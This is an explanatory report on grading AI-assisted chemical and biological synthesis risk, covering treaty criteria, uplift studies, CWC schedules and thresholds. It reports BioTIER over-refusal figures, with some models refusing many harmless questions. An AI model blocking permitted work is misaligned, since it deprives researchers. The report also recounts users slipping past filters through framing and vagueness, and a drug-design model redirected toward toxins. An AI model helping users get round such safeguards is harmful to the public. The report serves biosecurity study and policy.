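# Risk tiers for AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis

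## What a risk tier grades

A risk tier is a grade of danger that triggers stated safeguards or legal duties. Microbiologists have long used one such scale, the four biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's ventilation, protective clothing and access rules according to the pathogens inside it. AI developers and governments now apply the same idea to AI systems that help people make chemicals and biological materials. Many of these systems are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, knowledge of how molecules act on the body can help someone design a medicine or find a poison.

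"Synthesis" here means making a substance, whether a chemist builds a molecule from simpler ones or a supplier makes a strand of DNA to order. Depending on the tier, a developer may have to refuse some requests, check who its users are or hold a model back from release, and a laboratory may have to seek a licence. A grade that is too low leaves a danger without adequate safeguards, while one that is too high obstructs the people who develop drugs, vaccines and antidotes, who vastly outnumber those with bad intentions.

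### Substances, requests, projects and models

"Chemical and biological risk" from AI can mean the risk of a substance, a request, a research project or an AI model. A substance has measurable properties and a legal status that anyone can look up. A request is whatever a user asks of an AI system on one occasion. A research project has a purpose, a staff, facilities and results that build up over months, and any single request shows only a small part of it. An AI model's developer has to grade it before release, without knowing who will ask for what, so the developer has to consider the worst-intentioned user as well as the typical one.

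The four grades can differ even in a harmless case. Suppose a medicinal chemist has a candidate painkiller and asks a general AI model at what dose it is likely to damage the liver. The substance is toxic at some dose, as nearly every drug is, and is on no control list. The request is routine, since regulators want an answer before anyone tests the drug on people. The project is plainly beneficial. But the model may be able to give serious help to someone who wants a weapon. If so, its developer will have put it in a high tier, with monitoring that covers this chemist and every other user.

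If the same chemist, using the same molecule and model, instead asks how to make the drug more damaging, the request gets a higher grade because its purpose has changed. A filter that reacts to the word "toxicity" would treat the two requests alike, and a list of dangerous substances would catch neither. The general purpose criterion in treaty law already uses purpose, along with type and quantity, to determine whether a toxic substance is a prohibited weapon.

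### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone tests it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Likelihood is the chance that harm follows, which depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and what obstacles they face. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are applied.

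A rough formula shows how these fit together. Take a group of potential wrongdoers who make *n* serious attempts over some period. Let *p₀* be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the other tools available, *p₁* the chance with the model's help, and *S* the harm from a success. The risk that the model adds is then about

*n* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *S*

The term in brackets is the uplift. Capability enters only through *p₁*, and it may barely move it: an expert who could succeed anyway gains little, and a beginner who cannot do the physical work may fail despite excellent advice. (A model might also raise *n*, by tempting people who would not otherwise have tried.)

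Suppose a strong model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and safeguards bring it back down to 1.2%. The residual uplift is 0.2 percentage points. If a weaker model raises the chance only to 2%, but anyone can download and run it without safeguards, its residual uplift is 1 percentage point. With equal attempts and equal severity, the weaker model carries five times the residual risk. Nobody has trustworthy real values for *n* or *S*, so the formula is better for checking arguments than for calculating tiers.

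There is evidence that a model's capability and the uplift it provides can differ in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study that Amazon ran on a model before release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants in the chemical and biological parts were novices with no specialist experience, who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. Some planned a simulated attack with only a search engine, others with the model, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which was which. Plans made with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, yet the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. This result does not show that there was no uplift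 in chemistry and biology, and it concerns only written plans, which nobody carried out.

There is a similar gap between what AI models know and how much they help with bench work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, cites a test of specialised virology questions on which the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. It also cites a randomised trial of 153 novices, in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve performance on laboratory tasks. In a third study, on computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review concludes that uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. However, one analysis it cites argues that researchers overrate the hands-on skill required, and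 the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. It is reasonable to treat the need for hands-on skill as a real barrier, but its size is uncertain.

Uplift also depends on who receives it, so a single figure for a model leaves out differences between users. A person with some university biology may gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. Specialists mostly gain speed. Chan and colleagues add that states may gain little relative to their existing capabilities, though a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with trained staff and advanced facilities.

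A model's grade also depends on what it is compared with. Gupta and colleagues use public tools such as internet search as the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for a "High" grade, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses the tools that existed in 2021. If the current public tools include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little to them, and a long series of small increases could pass without any one counting as material. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it can lead a developer to restrict help that people could easily get elsewhere.

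### Why chemistry and biology differ

The harm a toxic chemical can do depends on how much of it there is. A few milligrams in a sealed vial may endanger one careless researcher, but to threaten a city, someone would have to make, store and spread far more. It therefore makes sense to regulate chemicals by quantity, and inspectors can look for a jump in scale as a warning sign.

Some biological agents replicate. The starting amount of a pathogen that spreads from person to person is a poor guide to the eventual harm, because infected people produce more of it. A rule that exempts small quantities makes sense for many chemicals but could be disastrous for such a pathogen. The amount released still matters a great deal for the many dangerous pathogens that do not spread readily between people. Part of the hazard in biology can also exist as information. A genetic sequence can be a computer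 file before anyone makes the DNA, so suppliers can check an order before making it.

Toxins have features of both biological and chemical hazards. Living things produce them, but they do not replicate, and they harm by dose, as other chemicals do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies to toxins whatever their origin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats them as toxic chemicals and names two, ricin and saxitoxin, in the strictest of its three lists. Those who grade AI models have to put toxins in one category or merge the two. Gupta and colleagues count toxins as biological. OpenAI uses a single category for biological and chemical threats, which avoids having to classify toxins but puts hazards that grow with production on the same scale as hazards that grow by infection.

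### Three kinds of AI system

General models answer questions and write text or code on any subject. Developers turn them into agents by letting them plan a series of steps and use software tools. For example, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a general agent with a set of chemistry skills for drug discovery, which it uses to search for compounds and propose new ring-shaped molecules. Such a system takes instructions in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to refuse some of them.

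Specialised design models have a narrower use, which is to predict or generate molecules, proteins or genetic sequences. Many work directly on sequences or structures, with no conversation in which a user might reveal a purpose. Chan and colleagues note that these biological models cannot recognise intent or refuse a request. They also cite analysts who counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools those analysts judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, which puts them beyond their makers' control.

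In the best-known warning about design models, researchers redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity and within hours had a computer-generated list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, describes an "execution gap" between designing a molecule and making it: many molecules take months or years to synthesise, and the top-scoring designs often disappoint once made. Coley was writing about medicines, but the gap applies to harmful designs too.

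A third kind of system narrows that gap by connecting a model to automated laboratory equipment. Two chemistry agents from 2023 made the idea widely known, both using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, which could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and operate laboratory hardware. It planned and carried out two well-known types of reaction, but people still moved the sample plates by hand, and the system needed a hint in a toy exercise on identifying coloured liquids. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, which gave the model 18 tools designed by experts.

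Both projects raised questions that also apply to later grading schemes. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) reports that ChemCrow's developers limited its access to tools to prevent misuse. This was an early safeguard on the whole system rather than on the model inside it. Bran and colleagues also found that GPT-4, used as a judge, could not tell its own clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's better ones. Anyone using AI to grade AI in chemistry has to address that result, although today's models are far better judges than GPT-4 was.

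Such systems now produce new chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes work in which the general model GPT-5.4 was paired with an automated laboratory owned by the company Molecule.one. Given an open-ended goal, the model proposed a way to improve a reaction that drug chemists use, and the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions to test and refine the idea. Average yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction delivers, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 representative cases by hand and saw an improvement in 11. The work took three months. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports a later project with Google's Gemini 4 that conceived and validated a new chemical process in 31 days.

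Chemists in the OpenAI project chose which four proposals to test, corrected experimental plans and kept control of the equipment. OpenAI warned against reading the result as evidence that the system could help with harmful applications, which the project did not test. That warning is fair, but the result does show that a general model can now contribute a useful idea in practical chemistry. A developer should count that as capability, even though the project did not measure how much the model would help a wrongdoer.

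Reliability lags behind speed in automated laboratories. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. The laboratory's 2023 paper, which reported dozens of new materials, needed a correction after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a comparable mistake by Google's biology agent, which concluded that it had found a better molecule when a control experiment showed that it had not. The next round went better after the agent revised its design rules.

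Autonomy is distinct from danger. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) sets out six levels of autonomy, from an ordinary computational tool at level 0 to open-ended science without human intervention at level 5, and insists that researchers report autonomy separately from capability and from risk. A highly capable system may work under close supervision because it is dangerous. Connections between systems do affect the grade, however. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk on its own, and higher when the user also has access to DNA synthesis or to autonomous equipment. They offer their tiers as a rule of thumb and do not claim to have validated them as a scoring system.

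### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below runs in rough order of concern, from ordinary chemistry to weapons production. It is a reading aid, and no government or company uses it as an official scale.

| Rung | What it covers | What raises concern |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial synthesis | Making a medicine, a dye or a vaccine component | Only ordinary laboratory hazards |
| Ambiguous dual-use work | Legitimate research whose results could also help someone do harm | The purpose is hard to judge from outside |
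| Small amounts of a toxic substance | Samples for testing an antidote or calibrating a detector | The material itself can injure or kill |
| A known mass-casualty agent | A weapon agent that someone has identified or made before | Severity, and a record of use or development |
| A novel agent | An agent with no close precedent | Control lists and medical treatments may not cover it |
| Mass production | Output sufficient for large-scale harm | Quantity, organisation and probable intent |

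The developers' thresholds match only a few rungs of the ladder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a version of OpenAI's thresholds in which "High" covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which corresponds to the fourth rung. "Critical" covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which corresponds to the fifth. It also covers a model that, once connected to equipment, can complete the whole cycle of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Automation has no rung of its own because it could speed up work on any of them.

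Gupta and colleagues defined "mass casualty" as at least 100 casualties, but another grader could defend a different number. The fifth rung has the least evidence behind it. AI-designed genomes have yielded 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but as of September 2026 Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen that experimenters then validated.

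The order of the rungs is also open to dispute. Tonnes of a familiar nerve agent would threaten more people than a gram of a new one, so in chemistry the top two rungs are in the right order. But a contagious pathogen could do enormous harm without anybody reaching the sixth rung, because it multiplies as it spreads and nobody has to manufacture it in bulk. Lower down, judging the risk requires facts beyond the substance itself. A vial of toxin in a hospital's antidote programme and an identical vial in a rented garage both belong on the third rung, and only the purpose, the people and the surrounding project distinguish them.

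## Separating beneficial from harmful synthesis

Before choosing a tier, a grader has to judge what a piece of work is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both contain a test for this, the general purpose criterion. Diplomats wrote it with factories and stockpiles in mind, so graders need to adapt it somewhat before applying it to a question put to an AI system.

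### The test in the treaties

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. All such chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to form them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

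Anyone who relies on the exception must therefore have both a permitted purpose and a quantity that fits it. For example, a laboratory may need a nerve agent to test gas masks, which is a permitted purpose, and a very small amount might fit it. A stock of several tonnes would be a chemical weapon even if the laboratory sincerely intended to use it for testing.

The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

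- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The fourth group shows how much the treaty's rules depend on purpose. Police may use tear gas to control a riot at home, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

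Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar test. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as vaccines do.) A peaceful purpose must justify the material, whereas the chemical treaty starts with what the holder intends. The convention has no exception for law enforcement. It also has no list of agents, so the ban extends to pathogens that nobody has yet described.

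Both treaties bind governments, which then pass laws for the people and companies under them. An AI developer that borrows the criterion has much less evidence than an inspector, who can count the drums in a warehouse. The developer sees some text and perhaps an account history.

### What a name leaves out

Many dangerous substances are also medicines or research tools, so a model that refused to discuss every substance on a list of dangerous ones would also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines, muscle spasticity and wrinkles. The CIA stockpiled saxitoxin in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists rely on it to study nerve signals.

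Some classes of drug act on the body in the same way as chemical weapons. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) points out that nerve agents block an enzyme that some medicines also block to treat the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules do not settle which substances are weapons, because they list the chemicals that inspectors monitor, while the Convention's ban on chemical weapons covers any toxic chemical, listed or not.

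A list of names also has the opposite weakness, because it cannot include molecules that do not exist yet. An experiment published in 2022, the basis for the best-known warning about design models, drew wide attention to this problem.

### The 2022 toxicity experiment

Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against chemical and biological weapons, invited a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to give a conference talk on how AI for drug discovery might be misused. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had built their software to steer drug candidates away from toxicity, and by their own account they had never considered misuse. After they redirected it toward toxicity for the talk, the software took less than six hours to generate about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted to be even more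 toxic. The team withheld the operational details and made none of the molecules.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design tool, but not that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody tested them. In remarks quoted by The Blaze, an American news site, Urbina said that a person who knew no chemistry would probably generate little of use, and that making a molecule in the real world "would be another barrier".

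In a detailed reply a few weeks after the paper appeared, Von Csefalvay agreed that such tools were open to misuse and had long been so. But he put the chance of an AI-generated agent ever posing a practical threat at "very, very low". He argued that no model of the time could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make. Predictions of a molecule's effect are also often wrong, as drug companies learn in expensive clinical trials, and a weapon needs properties other than toxicity, which the software did not assess. He saw little motive for designing new agents, because the old ones are lethal enough and existing antidotes should work against new ones that act in the same way. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hampered medical chemists without stopping anyone else.

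The point about making molecules is weaker than it was in 2022. General AI models now contribute to practical chemistry in automated laboratories, as OpenAI's work with GPT-5.4 showed, so the gap between designing a molecule and making it has narrowed. His point about motive is harder to dismiss, at least for nerve agents, because a new agent would bring a wrongdoer extra work and uncertainty for little gain in lethality.

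The experiment is hard to grade under the general purpose criterion. Its purpose was protective, since it was meant to warn people, and it involved no toxic material, so the treaty's check on quantities could not flag it. Yet someone else could have used the same file of molecules to cause harm. Because an AI system supplies information rather than material, a grader needs another way to measure how much help it gives.

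### Six questions for a grader

The treaty test can be turned into questions about a request:

| Factor | What the grader asks |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the result for, and would this request actually serve that end? |
| User | Who is asking, and is this the kind of work they do? |
| Substance | How much harm could it do, and can it spread from person to person? |
| Quantity | Does the amount fit the stated purpose? |
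| Specificity | Would the answer explain an idea, or give directions that someone could follow? |
| Oversight | Who else can see the project, and could they stop it? |

Purpose, substance and quantity come directly from the treaties. The other three compensate for what a developer cannot inspect. Specificity partly replaces the quantity an inspector would check, since a complete experimental plan gives much more help than a general account of how vaccines weaken a virus.

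The grader should not weigh the answers equally. If the worst possible outcome is a spoiled experiment, it hardly matters who is asking. If the substance could start an epidemic, the grader needs good evidence on everything else, and a small quantity does not make the request safe. Three generic requests show how this works.

**Predicting the toxicity of a medicine.** A chemist asks whether a candidate drug is likely to harm the heart, a request as routine as the earlier one about a painkiller and the liver. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review, describes models that give early warning of damage to the liver, heart and genes, which saves time, money and some animal testing. Models that flag one common danger to the heart score above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model should answer the chemist without asking for proof of identity, because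 the purpose is clear, the answer helps to avoid harm, and regulators will examine the drug before anyone sells it.

**Permitted defensive research.** A government laboratory wants to test an antidote against a known nerve agent. The agent is extremely dangerous, but both treaties expressly allow protective work. The laboratory should be able to say how many tests it plans and how much material they need, so that a grader can check whether the amount fits the tests. It should also have a licence and a safety committee. A general model can reasonably help any user summarise published antidote trials or choose a statistical test. More specific help should depend on a check of the laboratory and the project, which is the idea behind trusted access.

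A user may ask for detailed help with a biological project but refuse to say what the agent is or who the work is for. This does not prove bad intent, since drug companies routinely hide the identity of their molecules to keep competitors from patenting them first. But it leaves the grader unable to answer several of the six questions, so the decision depends on the others. If the visible part of the work is harmless, the model can help. If the work might involve a dangerous pathogen, the developer should limit the model to general information until someone supplies the missing facts. A stated purpose that does not fit the amount of material or the kind of help the user wants is more concerning than concealment, and the treaties' wording on types and quantities should help the grader spot it.

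Specialised design models cannot assess a user's purpose, so most of that judgement has to come before release. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, notes that a model that designs therapeutic antibodies against influenza could also be used for harm, and argues for reviewing risks and benefits early.

### How well models draw the line

A person can work through six questions for one request, but a general model has to sort millions of requests in seconds. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured how well current models do it. The team, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divided biological questions into three sets:

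- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 questions on the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The team recommends that developers remove this material from training data and that models refuse such questions from everyone except specially vetted safety testers.
- *Biomedical DURC* has 149 questions. The initials stand for "dual-use research of concern", a policy term for legitimate research with notable potential for misuse. Verified scientists with institutional oversight should get answers, and general users should not.
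- *Related Biology* has 144 harmless questions that a model should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, such as basic or widely known facts about virology and biosafety.

Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote all 542 questions by hand. Each question went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then used AI models to find gaps in coverage, and the experts wrote more questions to fill them. They varied the length, tone and directness of the questions and left the biological agent out of some, so that a model could not score well just by reacting to alarming words. Several AI firms helped fund the work, although the team reports that funders had no role in the questions or the analysis.

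The team put every question to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Three smaller AI models voted on whether each reply contained what the question asked for, unless a developer's filter had already blocked the reply. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and a vague reply counted as a refusal. The results for eight of the models show the range. "Hazardous" here covers the first two sets of questions.

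| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Same, on 2 July 2026 | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not rerun | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | not rerun | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1% | not rerun | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
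| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | not rerun | 98–100% |

The most cautious models also refused the largest share of harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of them, mostly in themes close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous. If one question in every 1,000 were hazardous and the rest resembled BioTIER's harmless set, a model with Sonnet 4.6's rates would almost always refuse the hazardous question, along with about 237 harmless ones. Ordinary biology questions are mostly further from the boundary, so the real rate of mistaken refusals should be lower, but the people affected are likely to be those working on infectious disease.

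Between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two runs, its refusals of hazardous questions rose by 28 percentage points while its answers to harmless ones barely changed, which is evidence that the trade-off is not fixed. Almost all of the later refusals came from a filter around the model, whereas none of the earlier ones had. Refusals of hazardous questions fell within weeks for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, by 15 and 12 points. Refusal rates therefore describe a model only at the time of testing, and developers have released newer models since.

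Most of the 52 models answered every question in one hazardous theme, which the team did not name for safety reasons. Only 10 of the 398 hazardous questions were consistently refused by every model. A single strict developer therefore offers limited protection, because users it refuses can turn to another developer's model.

Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or useful, so the rates measure access to information, not uplift. They also tested only single questions, with no long conversations or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. More fundamentally, BioTIER sorts questions by content, but whether a question in the middle set should be answered depends on who is asking. The benchmark leaves that decision to whoever verifies the user. The team lists obstacles to verifying users, including shared credentials, uneven oversight between institutions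 and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity.

### What credentials can prove

A report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

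In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help with vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another case, a researcher with a credible institutional background spent weeks discussing how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the uplift to be limited.

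The filters did less in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour for a state-linked laboratory. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Another researcher studied animal venoms in search of painkillers and other medicines. The last user redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep known threats away from novices, but these users were experts working on new compounds.

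A credential check would have done little to separate these people from other scientists, because they were scientists themselves. Many had the kind of institutional affiliation, funding and technical knowledge that a verification form covers. If anything, expertise increases the risk, since an expert can do more with a good answer.

A scientist can also be working on a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Those who believed this could have passed an interview about their purpose by answering honestly, because only an inner circle knew that the programme's purpose was harmful.

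A user's affiliation is also weak evidence of whether their work is harmful or beneficial. A military institute warrants a closer look, but the treaties permit protective research, and armies do a good deal of it. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states that it considers adversarial, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a rule that treated all of these users as weapons developers would usually have been wrong.

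Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw Anthropic's findings in advance, drew a firmer conclusion than the company did. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times report by Volz, quotes him calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein's version fits the published evidence better. Anthropic could establish only that users had evaded its ban on certain regions and, in some cases, disguised their work. It cited the regional rules when it closed the accounts in the two toxin cases. Breaking those rules is a sound reason to ban a customer, but it does not show what the research was for.

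Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, and Weber also wants to restrict them to trusted researchers. Anthropic's own cases suggest that such programmes will need to do more than verify users' identities. This gives a developer somebody to hold responsible and an institution to contact. To judge purpose, someone also has to follow the project over time and compare what the researchers say with what they order, make and publish. A funder or safety committee is usually better placed to do that than an AI company.

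For now, the companies make many of these decisions themselves. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that developers have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Anthropic had account records and its own staff's judgement. Outsiders cannot check its conclusions while the names remain secret, but publishing the names could have endangered scientists who had done nothing wrong.

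## Chemical controls: lists, purposes and quantities

Governments have graded toxic chemicals under a single international system since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty's general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, but inspectors cannot visit every factory that handles one. The treaty therefore adds three lists, called schedules, and a set of threshold quantities. These determine which chemicals a government must report, which sites inspectors routinely visit and which exports are legal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body, collects the reports and sends the inspectors.

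### The three schedules

The criteria for each schedule are in the treaty's chemical annex, available online as the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. Member states must take these criteria into account when deciding where a chemical belongs, but the annex has no scoring system, so they have room for judgement.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that pose a "high risk" to the treaty's aims. These include chemicals that have been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons. The schedule can also include close structural relatives of listed chemicals, other chemicals toxic enough to serve as weapons, and precursors one stage away from a listed agent. Another criterion is that the chemical has little or no permitted use. Schedule 1 lists the nerve agents, mustard agents, ricin and saxitoxin.

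Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a "significant risk". Part A lists chemicals that are themselves toxic enough to be used as weapons, and Part B lists precursors. Industry uses some of them but does not make them in large commercial quantities.

Schedule 3 chemicals pose a "risk" because they have been or might be used as weapons, or because they are important in making other scheduled chemicals. The difference from Schedule 2 is largely commercial. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) lists as one criterion for Schedule 3 that industry may produce the chemical in large quantities for permitted purposes.

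A chemical's schedule reflects both how dangerous it is and how much the civilian economy needs it, so the schedules are not a ranking of toxicity alone. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, is in Schedule 3, the lowest, because factories make it in bulk for ordinary products and would have to close under rules written for nerve agents. Chlorine, which soldiers used in the same war and again in Syria a century later, is in no schedule, although using it as a weapon violates the treaty.

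The schedules also govern trade. A member state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, except for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, which they may report at the time of transfer. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to the few countries outside the treaty. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries if the buyer's government first certifies the quantity, the end use and the end user, and promises that nobody will re-export the chemicals.

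### Quantities that trigger duties

The treaty's Verification Annex sets quantities for each schedule. Part VI, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, contains the rules for Schedule 1. Parts VII, VIII and IX cover Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic chemicals, respectively. Amounts in the table are annual unless marked otherwise.

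| Chemical and setting | Declaration to the OPCW | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: laboratory doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work | None below 100 g | None below 100 g |
| Schedule 1: other approved facility for the same purposes | Above 100 g, with a limit of 10 kg | Above 100 g |
| Schedule 1: one approved facility for protective work | Any amount, with a limit of 10 kg | Any amount |
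| Schedule 1: a country's "single small-scale facility" | Any amount, within the national ceiling | Any amount |
| Schedule 1: whole country | Ceiling of 1 tonne, both held at any time and acquired in a year | Inspectors check that production stays under the ceiling |
| Schedule 2A: the one chemical marked with an asterisk | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A: all others | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
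| Schedule 2B | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals: total for a site | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Above 200 tonnes |

Purpose still matters within Schedule 1. A hospital laboratory that makes 50 grams for medical research does not have to declare it under the treaty, though national law may require a licence. A defence laboratory that makes the same amount to test gas masks must work at an approved, declared facility. Protective work is legal, but it is a plausible cover for a weapons programme, so it makes sense for the treaty to require more openness about it.

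A country that wants to make more than these small amounts must do so at its single small-scale facility. Its government must send the OPCW a detailed technical description of the facility at least 180 days before operations begin, then a forecast before each year and a report after it. Inspectors visit the site and can monitor it with their own instruments. How often and how closely they inspect depends on the risk from the chemicals, the facility and the work done there.

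The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemical, so a factory that buys it for its own use may have to declare even if it makes none. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, which India's treaty office, the National Authority CWC, wrote for local companies, says that a site above the inspection threshold will have its first inspection within a year of its initial declaration. The Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production.

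The last two rows of the table apply to unlisted chemicals. "Discrete organic chemicals" is the treaty's term for nearly all distinct carbon compounds, and it covers a large part of the chemical industry. According to UK government guidance (2016), sites that make these chemicals are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". A plant that makes a harmless product today might be able to make something else next year. The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because many known weapon agents contain one of those elements. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

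None of these quantities is safe. The Schedule 3 declaration threshold is 300,000 times the laboratory exemption for Schedule 1, yet a few tonnes of some Schedule 3 chemicals could kill many people. The thresholds are a compromise between the danger and the limited number of sites that governments and inspectors can handle. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports "restoring 241 industry inspections" a year, while several thousand sites worldwide are open to inspection.

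### One chemical at three volumes

Suppose a company makes a Schedule 3 chemical at a single plant and sells it to manufacturers of household goods. It makes no other scheduled chemical.

At 20 tonnes a year, the plant is below the declaration threshold, so the company files no treaty declaration and gets no routine inspection. It still may not make or sell the chemical for use as a weapon. If it exports to a country outside the treaty, it must get a certificate from the buyer's government, even for a small order. Any member state that suspects a breach can also ask for a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not.

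At 120 tonnes, the site has to appear in two of its government's declarations. One covers the past year and is due within 90 days of its end, and the other covers production planned for the coming year. The company only has to reveal that its output falls between 30 and 200 tonnes. This protects commercial secrets, but a site's production could rise sixfold within that band without changing the declared figure. At its current output, the site is also below the threshold for routine inspection.

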